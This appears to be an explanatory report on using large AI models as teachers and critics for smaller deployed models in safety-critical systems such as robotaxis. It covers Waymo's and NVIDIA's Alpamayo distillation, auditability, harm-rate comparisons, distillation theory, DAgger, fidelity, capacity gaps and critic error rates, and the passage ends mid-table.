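# Large models as trainers of small deployed models in safety-critical systems

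## Deploying a large model or using it to train a smaller one

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include the automated driver in a robotaxi, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer and an insulin pump. Developers increasingly use machine learning for the part of such a system that makes decisions, and the models with the widest knowledge tend to be the largest and slowest. A developer who wants that knowledge in a product can either install the large model there or keep it in a data centre and use it to train a smaller model, which then runs in the product on its own.

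A large model here means one with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on broad data, whose decisions nobody can trace or prove correct with present methods. When developers use its outputs to train a smaller model, the large model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. In this training, called distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal features.

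### Waymo and NVIDIA

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its version in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The core is a large model that Waymo calls its Foundation Model, with two input paths. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini so the car could interpret unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside a physically clear lane. A decoder uses both streams to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car.

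Waymo adapts this model into three kinds of teacher, for driving, simulating traffic, and judging driving (the Critic's job), and distils each into students. Waymo writes that the teachers are "too big to run on vehicles for real-time decision making". They are also too big to run in the cloud over the hundreds of millions of miles that Waymo wants to simulate and evaluate, so it distils even the models that never enter a car. The onboard student has the same general structure as the Foundation Model, and a separate validation layer checks the paths it proposes.

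Waymo has not disclosed the size of any of these models. It says distillation retains the teachers' superior performance, but gives no figure for fidelity (how often a student gives the same output as its teacher) and no test comparing the two. *ML at Waymo*, a conference talk by the head of its machine-learning platform (Tsui, 2026), shows the same components, also without sizes. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over more than 100 million autonomous miles. This is good evidence about the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps, student and validation layer, but it doesn't isolate the student's contribution.

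The chipmaker NVIDIA has published much more, because it offers its models to other companies. It announced the Alpamayo family on 5 January 2026. Each model takes camera video and produces a planned path with a written explanation, which NVIDIA calls a Chain-of-Causation trace. In the announcement, NVIDIA presented the models as teachers for carmakers to distil, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". In August its fact sheet, *LLM Info*, still listed "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" among the common mistakes about the models.

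| Model | Parameters | Released | Where NVIDIA means it to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 10 billion | January 2026 | Data centre |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | 2026 | Data centre |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | August 2026 | Data centre |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | about 2.6 billion | November 2026 | Car |

NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge on 10 November in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). The model is designed for NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, where it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to planned path. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports in *英伟达博客发声* that NVIDIA had Alpamayo 2 Super write explanations for driving footage and trained Edge on them offline. The Alpamayo 2 family therefore now includes both a teacher model and a student trained on its output.

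It is hard to say how much performance the student lost. Leiphone gives Edge's average path error as 0.52 metres at five seconds over 1,392 samples, while NVIDIA gives Super's as 0.911 metres at 6.4 seconds over 1,434 samples. Errors grow with the length of the prediction, so the lower figure doesn't show that Edge drives better. There is also little road experience, since in August NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

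### Three arrangements

In direct deployment, the large model itself makes decisions in the running product. This is already technically possible for some large models. NVIDIA reports successful urban road tests of Alpamayo 1, then called Alpamayo-R1, with a delay of 99 milliseconds.

In teacher-only use, the large model takes part in development, and only a student runs in the product.

In checked deployment, a learned model makes decisions, and a separate component can veto or replace them while the product runs. The learned model can be any size, so a developer can combine checked deployment with either of the other two approaches. Waymo combines it with teacher-only use.

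Alpamayo 2 Edge fits both categories. It is a student model, and the 34-billion-parameter teacher stays out of the car. But it is also a large model, with more than two billion parameters, and is built on a general-purpose reasoning model. Whoever certifies the car faces most of the difficulties that direct deployment would bring.

### Why developers choose a student

The reasons companies publish for deploying a smaller model are mostly about engineering and money. Waymo does all its driving computation on the vehicle, within milliseconds. *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes custom chips that deliver more than 1,000 trillion operations per second, liquid cooling shared with the vehicle, and a computer built as two independent halves so that one can take over if the other fails. The system must also conserve the battery and leave room in the boot. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+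 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo says it uses teacher-student models to optimise onboard compute, and that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control.

NVIDIA's reasons are similar. Alpamayo 2 Super needs about 76 gigabytes of memory at its peak, and the Thor computer has 64. NVIDIA also recommends "matching the right model to the right job at the right cost". The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out a commercial side to this, since NVIDIA gives the teacher away and sells the in-car hardware for which it tunes the students.

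Speed is the only item on this list that is also a safety reason, because a correct decision is no use if it arrives too late. *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026), a study of driving models, reports that its 78-billion-parameter teacher took 455 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) on two workstation graphics cards, compared with 68 milliseconds for its 8-billion-parameter student. A car at 108 kilometres per hour covers 30 metres a second, so it would travel nearly 14 metres while the teacher produced one token, and some 270 metres during a twenty-token explanation. It would travel about 40 metres while the student produced the same explanation, which is still a long way.

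But once a model reliably meets the task's deadline, more speed does little for safety. Hardware limits also loosen over time. Waymo says it has increased its onboard computing power twentyfold in eight years. Alpamayo 2 Super may also need less memory than NVIDIA's peak measurement suggests, because NVIDIA used 16-bit numbers, at which the model's 34 billion parameters take up 68 gigabytes. At 8 bits they would take up 34 gigabytes, which would leave room on Thor, although the model might be less accurate and could well still be too slow. If a developer trains a student only because the teacher doesn't fit on the hardware, that reason will probably disappear within a few generations of chips.

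The safety reason for deploying a small model that would still apply if hardware improved is that people can check it more thoroughly than a large one. Waymo doesn't make this argument. Its ten lessons include a warning that "you can't build trust with a black box", but its remedy is the independent validation layer, and another lesson is that fewer, larger models are better. Any argument that small models make a system safer because they are easier to audit has to come from somewhere other than the industry's account of its own choices.

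### What "auditable" means

A model is auditable to the extent that it is open to four checks:

- reading the decision rule, so that a person can follow it from input to output;
- proving properties of it, for instance that it never commands acceleration when an obstacle is within some distance;
- testing it exhaustively, on every input it could receive;
- tracing its behaviour to the data that produced it.

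Making a model smaller does not necessarily make it readable. A person can follow a list of twenty rules, but even a network with a million parameters is too large to read, and a student model with a billion passes few of the four checks. Proof (formal verification) does depend on size, because the work grows steeply with the size of the network and the range of inputs the proof has to cover.

Whether a network can be tested exhaustively depends mainly on how many inputs it can receive. A single high-definition colour image has about 6.2 million brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has about 15 million digits. No tester can cover that many, however small the network. But if a student receives only a few numbers, such as the distance, bearing and speed of another aircraft, an engineer can divide its whole input range into parts and check each one.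 Giving a student a narrow job therefore helps as much with auditing as giving it few parameters.

Tracing a student's behavior to its training data depends on records, and a teacher can make this harder because the student also learns from the teacher's outputs. Anyone tracing a bad habit of the student may therefore have to search the teacher's training data too. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million explanations, which it holds privately; its public dataset has 1,700 hours. By contrast, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a 68-million-parameter driving model that the research group KE:SAI released in November. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public recordings of human driving and published the full recipe. An outsider can inspect everything that went into the model and retrain it without suspect data in under a day on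 one eight-GPU machine. This isn't enough to explain a particular decision, but a carmaker can do far less with a student of Alpamayo 2 Super.

NVIDIA uses the word more loosely, calling Alpamayo's decisions "inspectable and auditable" in its fact sheet because the model writes an explanation next to each planned path. The explanation can help an engineer work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action, but it is another output of the model and can disagree with what the car does. NVIDIA reports that further training improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%, so the two did not always match before, and the figure doesn't show that they always match now. According to Leiphone, Alpamayo 2 Edge also omits the explanation when it classifies the driving as routine, so there will be no explanation to read if it misjudges a dangerous scene as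 routine. A written explanation is useful evidence, but it doesn't amount to any of the four checks.

### Comparing harm rates

To compare the arrangements, one needs a quantity that counts both the errors a model makes and the errors that somebody or something stops. The harm rate does this. For each kind of situation *i* that the system meets, let *f* be how often it occurs, *e* the chance that the model makes a wrong decision in it, and *m* the chance that the error gets past every check, both before release and at run time. Then:

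harm rate = Σ *fᵢ* × *eᵢ* × *mᵢ*

An audit before release lowers *m* by finding errors in time for the developer to fix them. A component that vetoes bad decisions on the road also lowers *m*, while a more capable model lowers *e*. For simplicity, the formula treats all harms as equally bad, but adding a severity weight to each term would not change the reasoning.

An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison can depend on the share of the student's errors that an audit catches. Suppose that 99.9% of situations are ordinary and 0.1% are rare. The large model errs in one ordinary situation in a million and one rare situation in a thousand, and checks catch half of its errors. The student errs at the same rate in ordinary situations but in five rare situations in a thousand.

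| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Harm from ordinary situations | Harm from rare situations | Total per million situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large model, 50% of errors caught | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Student, 90% caught everywhere | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Student, 90% caught in ordinary situations, 50% in rare ones | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

With a thorough audit, the student is safer than the large model even though it makes three times as many errors in total. If the audit is weak in rare situations, the student does more than two and a half times as much harm as the large model. On these numbers, the two do equal harm when the audit catches 82% of errors in rare situations. If the audit catches 90% of errors in all situations, the student is safer until it errs about nine times as often as the large model in rare situations.

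The third row is a realistic worry because testing is the usual way to find errors, and rare or unforeseen situations are the hardest to test. Proof is less exposed to this problem because a proof for a range of inputs covers the rare ones as firmly as the common ones, though it doesn't cover inputs outside that range or properties that nobody stated. So it matters a good deal which of the four checks a student passes.

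The large model's catch rate isn't fixed either. If a run-time check caught 90% of its errors in both kinds of situation, its total would fall to 0.2 per million, well below the student's 0.6. This is the simplest argument for deploying the large model with a check. It also means that a student's audit has to do better than the best available check on the large model, not just better than no check.

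### How much worse students are

The example assumes that the student is worse in rare situations, which published comparisons do not clearly show. In *Outcome-Guided Distillation*, the driving score fell about 5%, from 7.639 for the teacher to 7.240 for the distilled system, and the average path error rose by about 1%. Because these are averages over a test set, the lower score could mean slightly worse driving everywhere or much worse driving in a few scenes, and the harm rate would be very different in the two cases.

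A student model sometimes outperforms its teacher. *Orion-Lite* (2026) replaced a 7-billion-parameter language model inside a driving system with a small decoder, and the student consistently beat its teacher on Bench2Drive, a test in which the simulated scene responds to what the car does. The student had learned from recorded correct paths as well as from the teacher, so it did not have to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

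Size by itself also made little difference in NVIDIA's own tests. NVIDIA argues that the extra capacity of the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super helps it generalise from sparse examples, as rare situations require. But on samples that NVIDIA selected as challenging, the model's path error was 0.911 metres, against 0.916 for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. In simulated driving, where higher scores are better, NVIDIA reports 1.50 ± 0.13 for the larger model and 1.37 ± 0.10 for the smaller, and those ranges overlap.

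KE:SAI's 68-million-parameter model scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the same simulator, AlpaSim, with less than a hundredth of their parameters and no large driving model as its teacher. About seven hours of its training data came from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have given it some advantage there. Even so, the result suggests that a small driving model can perform well without a large teacher. It is weaker evidence of how such a model would handle the rarest events, because a simulator built from recorded drives can only contain the kinds of scene that somebody has recorded.

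## The large model as supervisor

A student can come close to its teacher's average score, and sometimes beat it, while giving different answers in many individual cases. This happens because of what the large model passes on to the student during training.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard form of the method for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier computes a score *z* for each category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

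*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal without changing their order. Suppose a teacher sees a blurred shape at the roadside and scores it 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 0 for road sign (invented numbers, rounded):

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Road sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
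| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability at temperature 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A human label for this image would be "pedestrian". The teacher's probabilities also show that a cyclist is a much more plausible alternative than a road sign. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that when several categories get high probabilities, the image probably lies near the boundary between them, which a single label also can't convey.

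Training repeats the same few steps over many inputs:

1. Run the teacher at a raised temperature and record its probabilities.
2. Run the student on the same input at the same temperature, and measure the mismatch.
3. If the true label is known, also measure the mismatch between that label and the student's output at temperature 1.
4. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce a weighted sum of the two mismatches.

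The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, CE(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, where *p* is the target and *q* the student's output. The quantity to reduce, called the loss, is then:

loss = (1 − λ) × CE(true label, student at temperature 1) + λ × τ² × CE(teacher at τ, student at τ)

The weight λ sets how much the teacher's outputs count in the loss. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the true labels had considerably less weight than the teacher's outputs. The factor τ² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the gradients from the teacher's term by about the same factor. Once trained, the student runs at temperature 1.

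Suppose two half-trained students score the roadside shape as a pedestrian, cyclist or road sign. The first gives scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the second gives 3, 1 and 2, ranking the road sign above the cyclist. Both give the pedestrian a probability of 0.67, so their loss on the true label is the same. The second student's loss on the teacher's probabilities is higher, by 0.10 at temperature 1 and by 0.48 at temperature 4 (including the τ² factor). This correction is useful for a car because cyclists, unlike road signs, move.

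Training a small model to match a large model's probabilities can improve its accuracy substantially. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors and a smaller one that made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In speech recognition, a single distilled model classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for its teacher, a group of ten models, and 58.9% for the same model trained without a teacher.

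### Copying answers or internal features

Often the developer has only the teacher's final answer, such as a category, a planned path or a written explanation. Training on these answers (hard labels) doesn't require the teacher's scores, and the student can be any kind of model, even a decision tree. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Edge partly on explanations that the larger model wrote. With hard labels, however, the student learns nothing about the teacher's second choice or how close it was to the first.

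The student can also learn to match the teacher's features, the numbers the teacher computes internally on the way to its answer. NVIDIA suggested both methods to carmakers when it released Alpamayo 1, as "output or feature supervision". Dao, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) used feature matching on robots in *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA*. Their teacher was the part of a 16-billion-parameter world model that interprets images. A world model is trained to predict how a scene will develop. They ran the teacher once over the training frames and stored one averaged set of features per camera view. They then trained a 0.8-billion-parameter student to make its own image features, after a conversion step, point in the same direction as the stored ones.

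The student learned its actions from recorded demonstrations, not from the teacher. It may have gained some of the teacher's grasp of physical scenes, but there is no reason to expect it to make the same decisions. An engineer who knew how the world model behaved as a robot controller would still know little about how the student behaves.

### Why drivers and pilots are harder to copy

A classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next. But if a student steers slightly too far left, the next camera frame comes from a position the teacher might never have been in. The student has had no training there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the positions it was trained on.

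Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost over *T* decisions. If the student differs from the teacher with probability ε in the situations that the teacher encounters, then:

*J*(student) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *T*²ε

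One factor of *T* appears because there are *T* chances to make a first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil every decision after it. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost really does grow this fast. If instead ε is the student's rate of disagreement in the situations that the student itself reaches, a better bound applies:

*J*(student) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *uTε*

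Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, *T* is 600 over one minute. With an ε of 1 in 100,000, the first bound allows an extra cost of 3.6, equivalent to several completely wrong decisions every minute. With the same ε and a *u* of 10, the second bound allows 0.06, or about one such decision every 17 minutes.

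The improvement depends on *u* being small, so the teacher must be able to recover from the student's mistakes within a few steps. A driver can usually correct a drift within the lane, but if the student has pulled out in front of a lorry, even a perfect driver may not be able to recover. In the worst case *u* grows in proportion to *T*, and the second bound is no better than the first. Training on situations the student itself reaches therefore helps most with errors that build up, and least with single errors that are immediately fatal.

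Continuous actions, such as steering angles and control forces, are also difficult to imitate because the student is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for simple student policies the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control systems that look harmless. A deviation that grows by 5% at each step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from fixed recordings can avoid this exponential growth. The paper also finds ways to limit the error, including more expressive students and demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations.

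### Letting the student act while the teacher labels

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer first trains a student on recordings of the teacher. The student then controls the system, and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The developer adds these labeled situations to the dataset, trains a new student on all of it, and repeats the process.

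In a test on a kart-racing game, a student trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve as it got more of them. The laps were all much alike, and almost none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, at one lap per round, the student never fell off the track. A similar problem arose in Super Mario. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a student trained only on the expert's play got stuck whenever it ended up right next to one. DAgger added those positions to the training data, and later students learned to get out of them.

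DAgger needs a supervisor to label a huge number of unusual situations, which is a good reason to use a large model. Human drivers are slow at this and find it unnatural to say how they would steer a car they aren't driving. A large model can label millions of frames overnight. DAgger also requires letting early student models make mistakes, which for cars and aircraft means training them in a simulator.

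The guarantee is only relative to the teacher, though. A large model trained on ordinary driving may have had very few training examples of cars halfway off the road, and those are the cases DAgger uses it to label. If its labels there are poor, the student will learn poor recoveries.

Developers now use the same idea to train language models and call it on-policy distillation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student that writes its own text and a teacher that scores it, so the student gets feedback on text that contains its own errors. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies this at an earlier stage of training. Its students continue a passage for up to 512 tokens, and a frozen teacher assesses 16 candidate tokens at each position. *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the method to robot arms, using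 several teachers to train one student.

Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, applied the method to driving. Their planner reads a text description of the scene and writes a short piece of reasoning, followed by six points the car should pass through over the next three seconds. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In half of the training examples, the student wrote the plan itself, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. The average path error was 0.373 metres with this method, compared with 0.579 metres for a reinforcement-learning version in which the teacher only rated the token the student had chosen.

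But the student in this study learns to cope only with errors it made earlier in the same plan, such as a first point that is slightly off. The car never carries out the plan, and the next scene always comes from the recording. So neither the training nor the test includes the drift that DAgger was designed to correct, where the vehicle itself ends up somewhere unfamiliar.

### Results in driving and robotics

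The most informative studies report results for the teacher, the student, and the same small model trained without a teacher. *WPT* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for driving. Its teacher proposes many paths, uses a world model to predict how the scene will develop, and picks the path that scores best for safety, comfort and similarity to human driving. The student learns from the teacher's internal planning features and path scores. It produces a single path directly and runs up to 4.9 times faster.

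| Study | Teacher and student | Test | Teacher | Student | Small model without teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 8 billion to 1.7 billion parameters | nuScenes, path error | 0.355 m | 0.373 m | Not tested |
| | | nuScenes, collisions | 0.101% | 0.138% | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | World-model planner to single-path planner | nuScenes, path error | 0.61 m | 0.66 m | 0.88 m |
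| | | nuScenes, collisions | 0.11% | 0.24% | 1.06% |
| Dao and colleagues | 16 billion to 0.8 billion parameters | LIBERO, average success | Not given | 97.9% | 95.3% |
| | | LIBERO, long tasks | 97.6% | 93.8% | 92.6% |

The nuScenes benchmark consists of recorded drives, and a "collision" means the planned path overlaps with another road user in the recording. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The two driving studies may average path errors differently, so their figures shouldn't be compared with each other.

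In Jiang and colleagues' study, distillation closed about four-fifths of the gap in path error between the small model and the teacher, and slightly more of the gap in collisions. *DistillDrive* (2025) reports half as many collisions as SparseDrive, an existing planner, and 10% less path error.

In both driving studies in the table, the student's path error was only 5 to 8% higher than the teacher's, but its collision rate was 37% higher in one study and more than twice as high in the other. Path error mostly measures ordinary driving, so a student can do well on it and still do worse than its teacher in the few scenes where a collision is possible. However, the numbers of collisions are tiny. Afsharrad and colleagues tested on 5,119 frames, so the difference in collision rate between their teacher and student amounts to about two frames, which could easily be chance.

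The student gained 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points from its teacher on the three easier groups of LIBERO robot tasks. On the long tasks, where it had the most room to improve, it gained only 1.2 points, which is within the variation between test runs. On a second benchmark, of humanoid robots, the distilled student succeeded 50.5% of the time and the undistilled one 48.2%. An undistilled model five times larger reached 54.8%, so distillation made up for only part of the difference in size.

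### How closely students copy their teachers

None of these scores measures fidelity, which is how often the student and teacher agree. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured it in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). On handwritten digits, an easy task, a student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, the teacher was made of five networks, and the best student agreed with it on only about 86% of test images.

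Fidelity was low even when the student had exactly the same design as the teacher and could in principle have copied it perfectly, so the students' size does not explain the problem. More data helped only a little. The students did not match their teachers even on the data used for distillation. In one experiment, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on that data from 79% to 83%. Agreement reached nearly 100% only when the student's parameters started close to the teacher's final ones, which shows that a faithful student existed but ordinary training did not reach it.

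Fidelity figures also need a baseline, because much of the agreement that looks like copying comes from both models getting the answer right. Two models that are each right 99% of the time must agree at least 98% of the time, even if they never make the same mistake. Stanton and colleagues compared each teacher with students of a different, independently trained teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

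Low fidelity doesn't always hurt performance, since a student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it, as Orion-Lite did in driving. Later studies differ on how much fidelity matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity never reached 100% but that, on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and gains in language models. Both may well be right, because the first result comes from students with the same design as their teachers and the second from reasoning tasks.

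Tests of the teacher provide little evidence about where the student will fail, so a developer preparing a safety case has to run them again on the student, including the tests of rare situations.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

It seems natural to use the best teacher available. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this on language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text, using a loss for which lower is better. In outline, the law they fitted is:

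student's loss = teacher's loss + the student's shortfall in imitating the teacher

A better teacher lowers the first term but is harder to imitate, which raises the second. Beyond some point, the second term rises faster than the first falls. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its effect on how well the teacher predicts text, compared with how well the student could learn to do so by itself.

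An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that each size of student has one best size of teacher. For models that write out their reasoning, the teacher's style matters too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, small students often learn more from a smaller teacher's short explanations than from a stronger teacher's long ones, which may be too complex for them to absorb.

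This is relevant to NVIDIA's setup, where the 34-billion-parameter teacher is about 13 times the size of the in-car student and teaches it through written explanations. NVIDIA's introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super doesn't report a test of whether the older 10-billion-parameter model would teach a compact student better.

But a student can lose more performance when its teacher is weak. *Stochastic Self-Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distilled robot controllers into students of the same size that produce an action in one computing step instead of ten. With a strong teacher, the success rate on the LIBERO benchmark fell from 96.85% to 96.55%. With a teacher trained on few demonstrations, it fell from 77.1% to 68.6%. Because the sizes were equal, the results don't show the best ratio of teacher size to student size, but they suggest that a developer has to find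 the right teacher by experiment.

### What compression loses in rare cases

The training loss is an average over all training examples, so a situation that makes up one frame in 100,000 contributes roughly one part in 100,000 to the loss. A student with limited capacity reduces the loss more by improving slightly on common frames than by getting the rare situation right. The teacher's better labels don't change this unless the developer shows the student more of the rare frames.

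The best-known evidence that compression does this kind of damage comes from Hooker and colleagues' *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They compressed image classifiers by deleting connections or storing numbers less precisely, then compared many compressed and uncompressed copies. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the losses were concentrated in a small set of images. These tended to be unusual examples of their category, or images that people also found hard to label. Compression can also harm some categories and groups of people more than others. However, they studied shrinking an existing network, whereas distillation trains a new one with help from the old, and that help might protect the rare cases.

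An experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests that a large model (the teacher) can, up to a point, train a small one (the student) to recognise things missing from the student's training examples. They removed every 3 from the digits used for distillation, although the teacher had seen threes in its own training. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Most of its remaining errors came from a bias value that made it predict 3 too rarely. When the researchers corrected this one number, the student missed only 14 of the threes.

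This suggests that a student may be able to learn about an event it has never seen. But Hinton and colleagues chose the correction using test results that included threes, and a carmaker can't do that for an event of which it has no examples. Digits also resemble each other in ways that a burning vehicle and an ordinary traffic jam may not.

More recent results point to losses on difficult tasks, which are not necessarily rare. In *Stochastic Self-Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, the small loss from the strong teacher occurred mostly on long tasks, where Dao and colleagues' student also gained least. Afsharrad and colleagues show a scene in which the teacher turns and the student continues almost straight, ending with twice the teacher's path error.

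Benchmarks like these contain too few rare situations to settle the question. If one frame in a thousand is rare, a test of 5,119 frames contains about five rare ones. A developer would need several thousand rare frames to distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from one of five in a thousand. Getting that many would require either collecting millions of ordinary frames or searching deliberately for rare ones.

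### Waymo's scaling claim

Waymo writes that training large teachers first and then distilling them gives "much better scaling laws for the resulting students". A scaling law describes how performance improves as developers add parameters, data or computing power, so this claim goes further than saying that distillation works. To support it, Waymo would have to train small models of several sizes on comparable data, with and without a teacher, and show that the distilled ones improve faster or stay ahead throughout. Its post includes neither a curve comparing the two nor a score for an undistilled model.

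Waymo has published evidence for part of the argument. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that models that predict traffic and plan paths improve steadily with more training computation, including in tests where the model's actions affect what happens next. As the computing budget grows, the optimal model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the optimal amount of data. In the talk *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vanhoucke adds that performance also improves with more computation at run time. These results are a good reason to build large driving models, but they don't show how much of the advantage survives distillation. The run-time finding also counts somewhat against small students, which are meant to reduce computation in the car.

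Busbridge and colleagues came closest to testing the claim directly, in work on language models, and their results support it only under certain conditions. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if a teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. With enough data or computation, ordinary training always caught up. A developer who had to train a teacher just to produce one student did better to spend the whole budget on the student.

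Waymo meets the first condition, because its Foundation Model serves the driver, the simulator and the critic. It is hard to tell from outside whether Waymo meets the second. It has an enormous amount of data on ordinary driving, perhaps enough for a small model to learn it equally well without a teacher. It has far less data on burning vehicles and falling trees, so a teacher with wider knowledge could still help there. If so, distillation would help most in rare situations, but a student's limited capacity also does the most harm in them. Only tests on those situations could show which effect is larger.

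## The large model as critic

To test a student on rare failures, a developer must first find some, which means searching through a huge amount of uneventful driving. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, and its simulations run to tens of billions of miles. No team of people could watch all of that, so Waymo uses a critic, a model that scores or flags another model's behaviour.

### How Waymo uses its Critic

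Waymo calls the main process its outer learning loop. It starts from recordings of driverless trips:

1. The Critic goes through the driving logs and flags poor behaviour.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did.
3. Waymo retrains the driving model on those alternatives.
4. The retrained model drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks that the fix worked.
5. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

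An inner loop runs entirely in simulation and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually takes more of the actions that earn rewards. The simulator and the Critic together provide these rewards and penalties.

The Critic takes part in steps 1 and 4 of the outer loop. If it can't detect a kind of mistake, it won't flag that mistake in the logs or in a retrained model that still makes it. The critics that check the logs are also student models, so they may miss rare cases just as a student driving model may.

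### Filter, reward and evaluator

A critic can serve as a filter, selecting which recordings people review or a student trains on; as a source of reward, determining which behaviour reinforcement learning strengthens; or as an evaluator, assessing whether a new version looks fit for release. Waymo's Critic does all three, and its mistakes are more serious in some roles than in others.

| Use | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a miss |
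| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | Wasted review, or a good example lost | A failure stays uncorrected |
| Reward | The student avoids something harmless | The student does more of something harmful |
| Evaluator | A delayed release | A faulty version may reach the road |

A critic used as a filter doesn't need to be as trustworthy as a model that drives the car, by a wide margin. The driving model has a fraction of a second to choose an action, before it's clear what will happen next. The critic can spend minutes processing a ten-second clip, including the footage that shows whether a pedestrian stepped out. A person can also check the clips it flags before anything changes. If it flags harmless driving, the company wastes some labour, whereas a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. So a large model that nobody can audit might be acceptable as a filter even if it would be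 unacceptable as the driving model.

The argument is weaker for the other uses. In reinforcement learning, no person reviews each score, and training pushes the model toward behaviour that scores well. An evaluator that misses a fault is no better than no evaluator, and it is worse if the company has cut other tests in reliance on it.

Choosing good alternatives, as in step 2, also takes finer judgement than flagging bad driving. Waymo doesn't explain how it generates them, but one obvious method is to propose several paths and let a critic choose. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter critic and four candidate paths per scene. The critic's choices raised the driving score from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best path would have raised it to 93.0.

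### When almost every flag is wrong

Suppose that a fleet records a million short driving segments, of which 100 are bad. A critic catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (all invented numbers):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad segments | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable segments | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All segments | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

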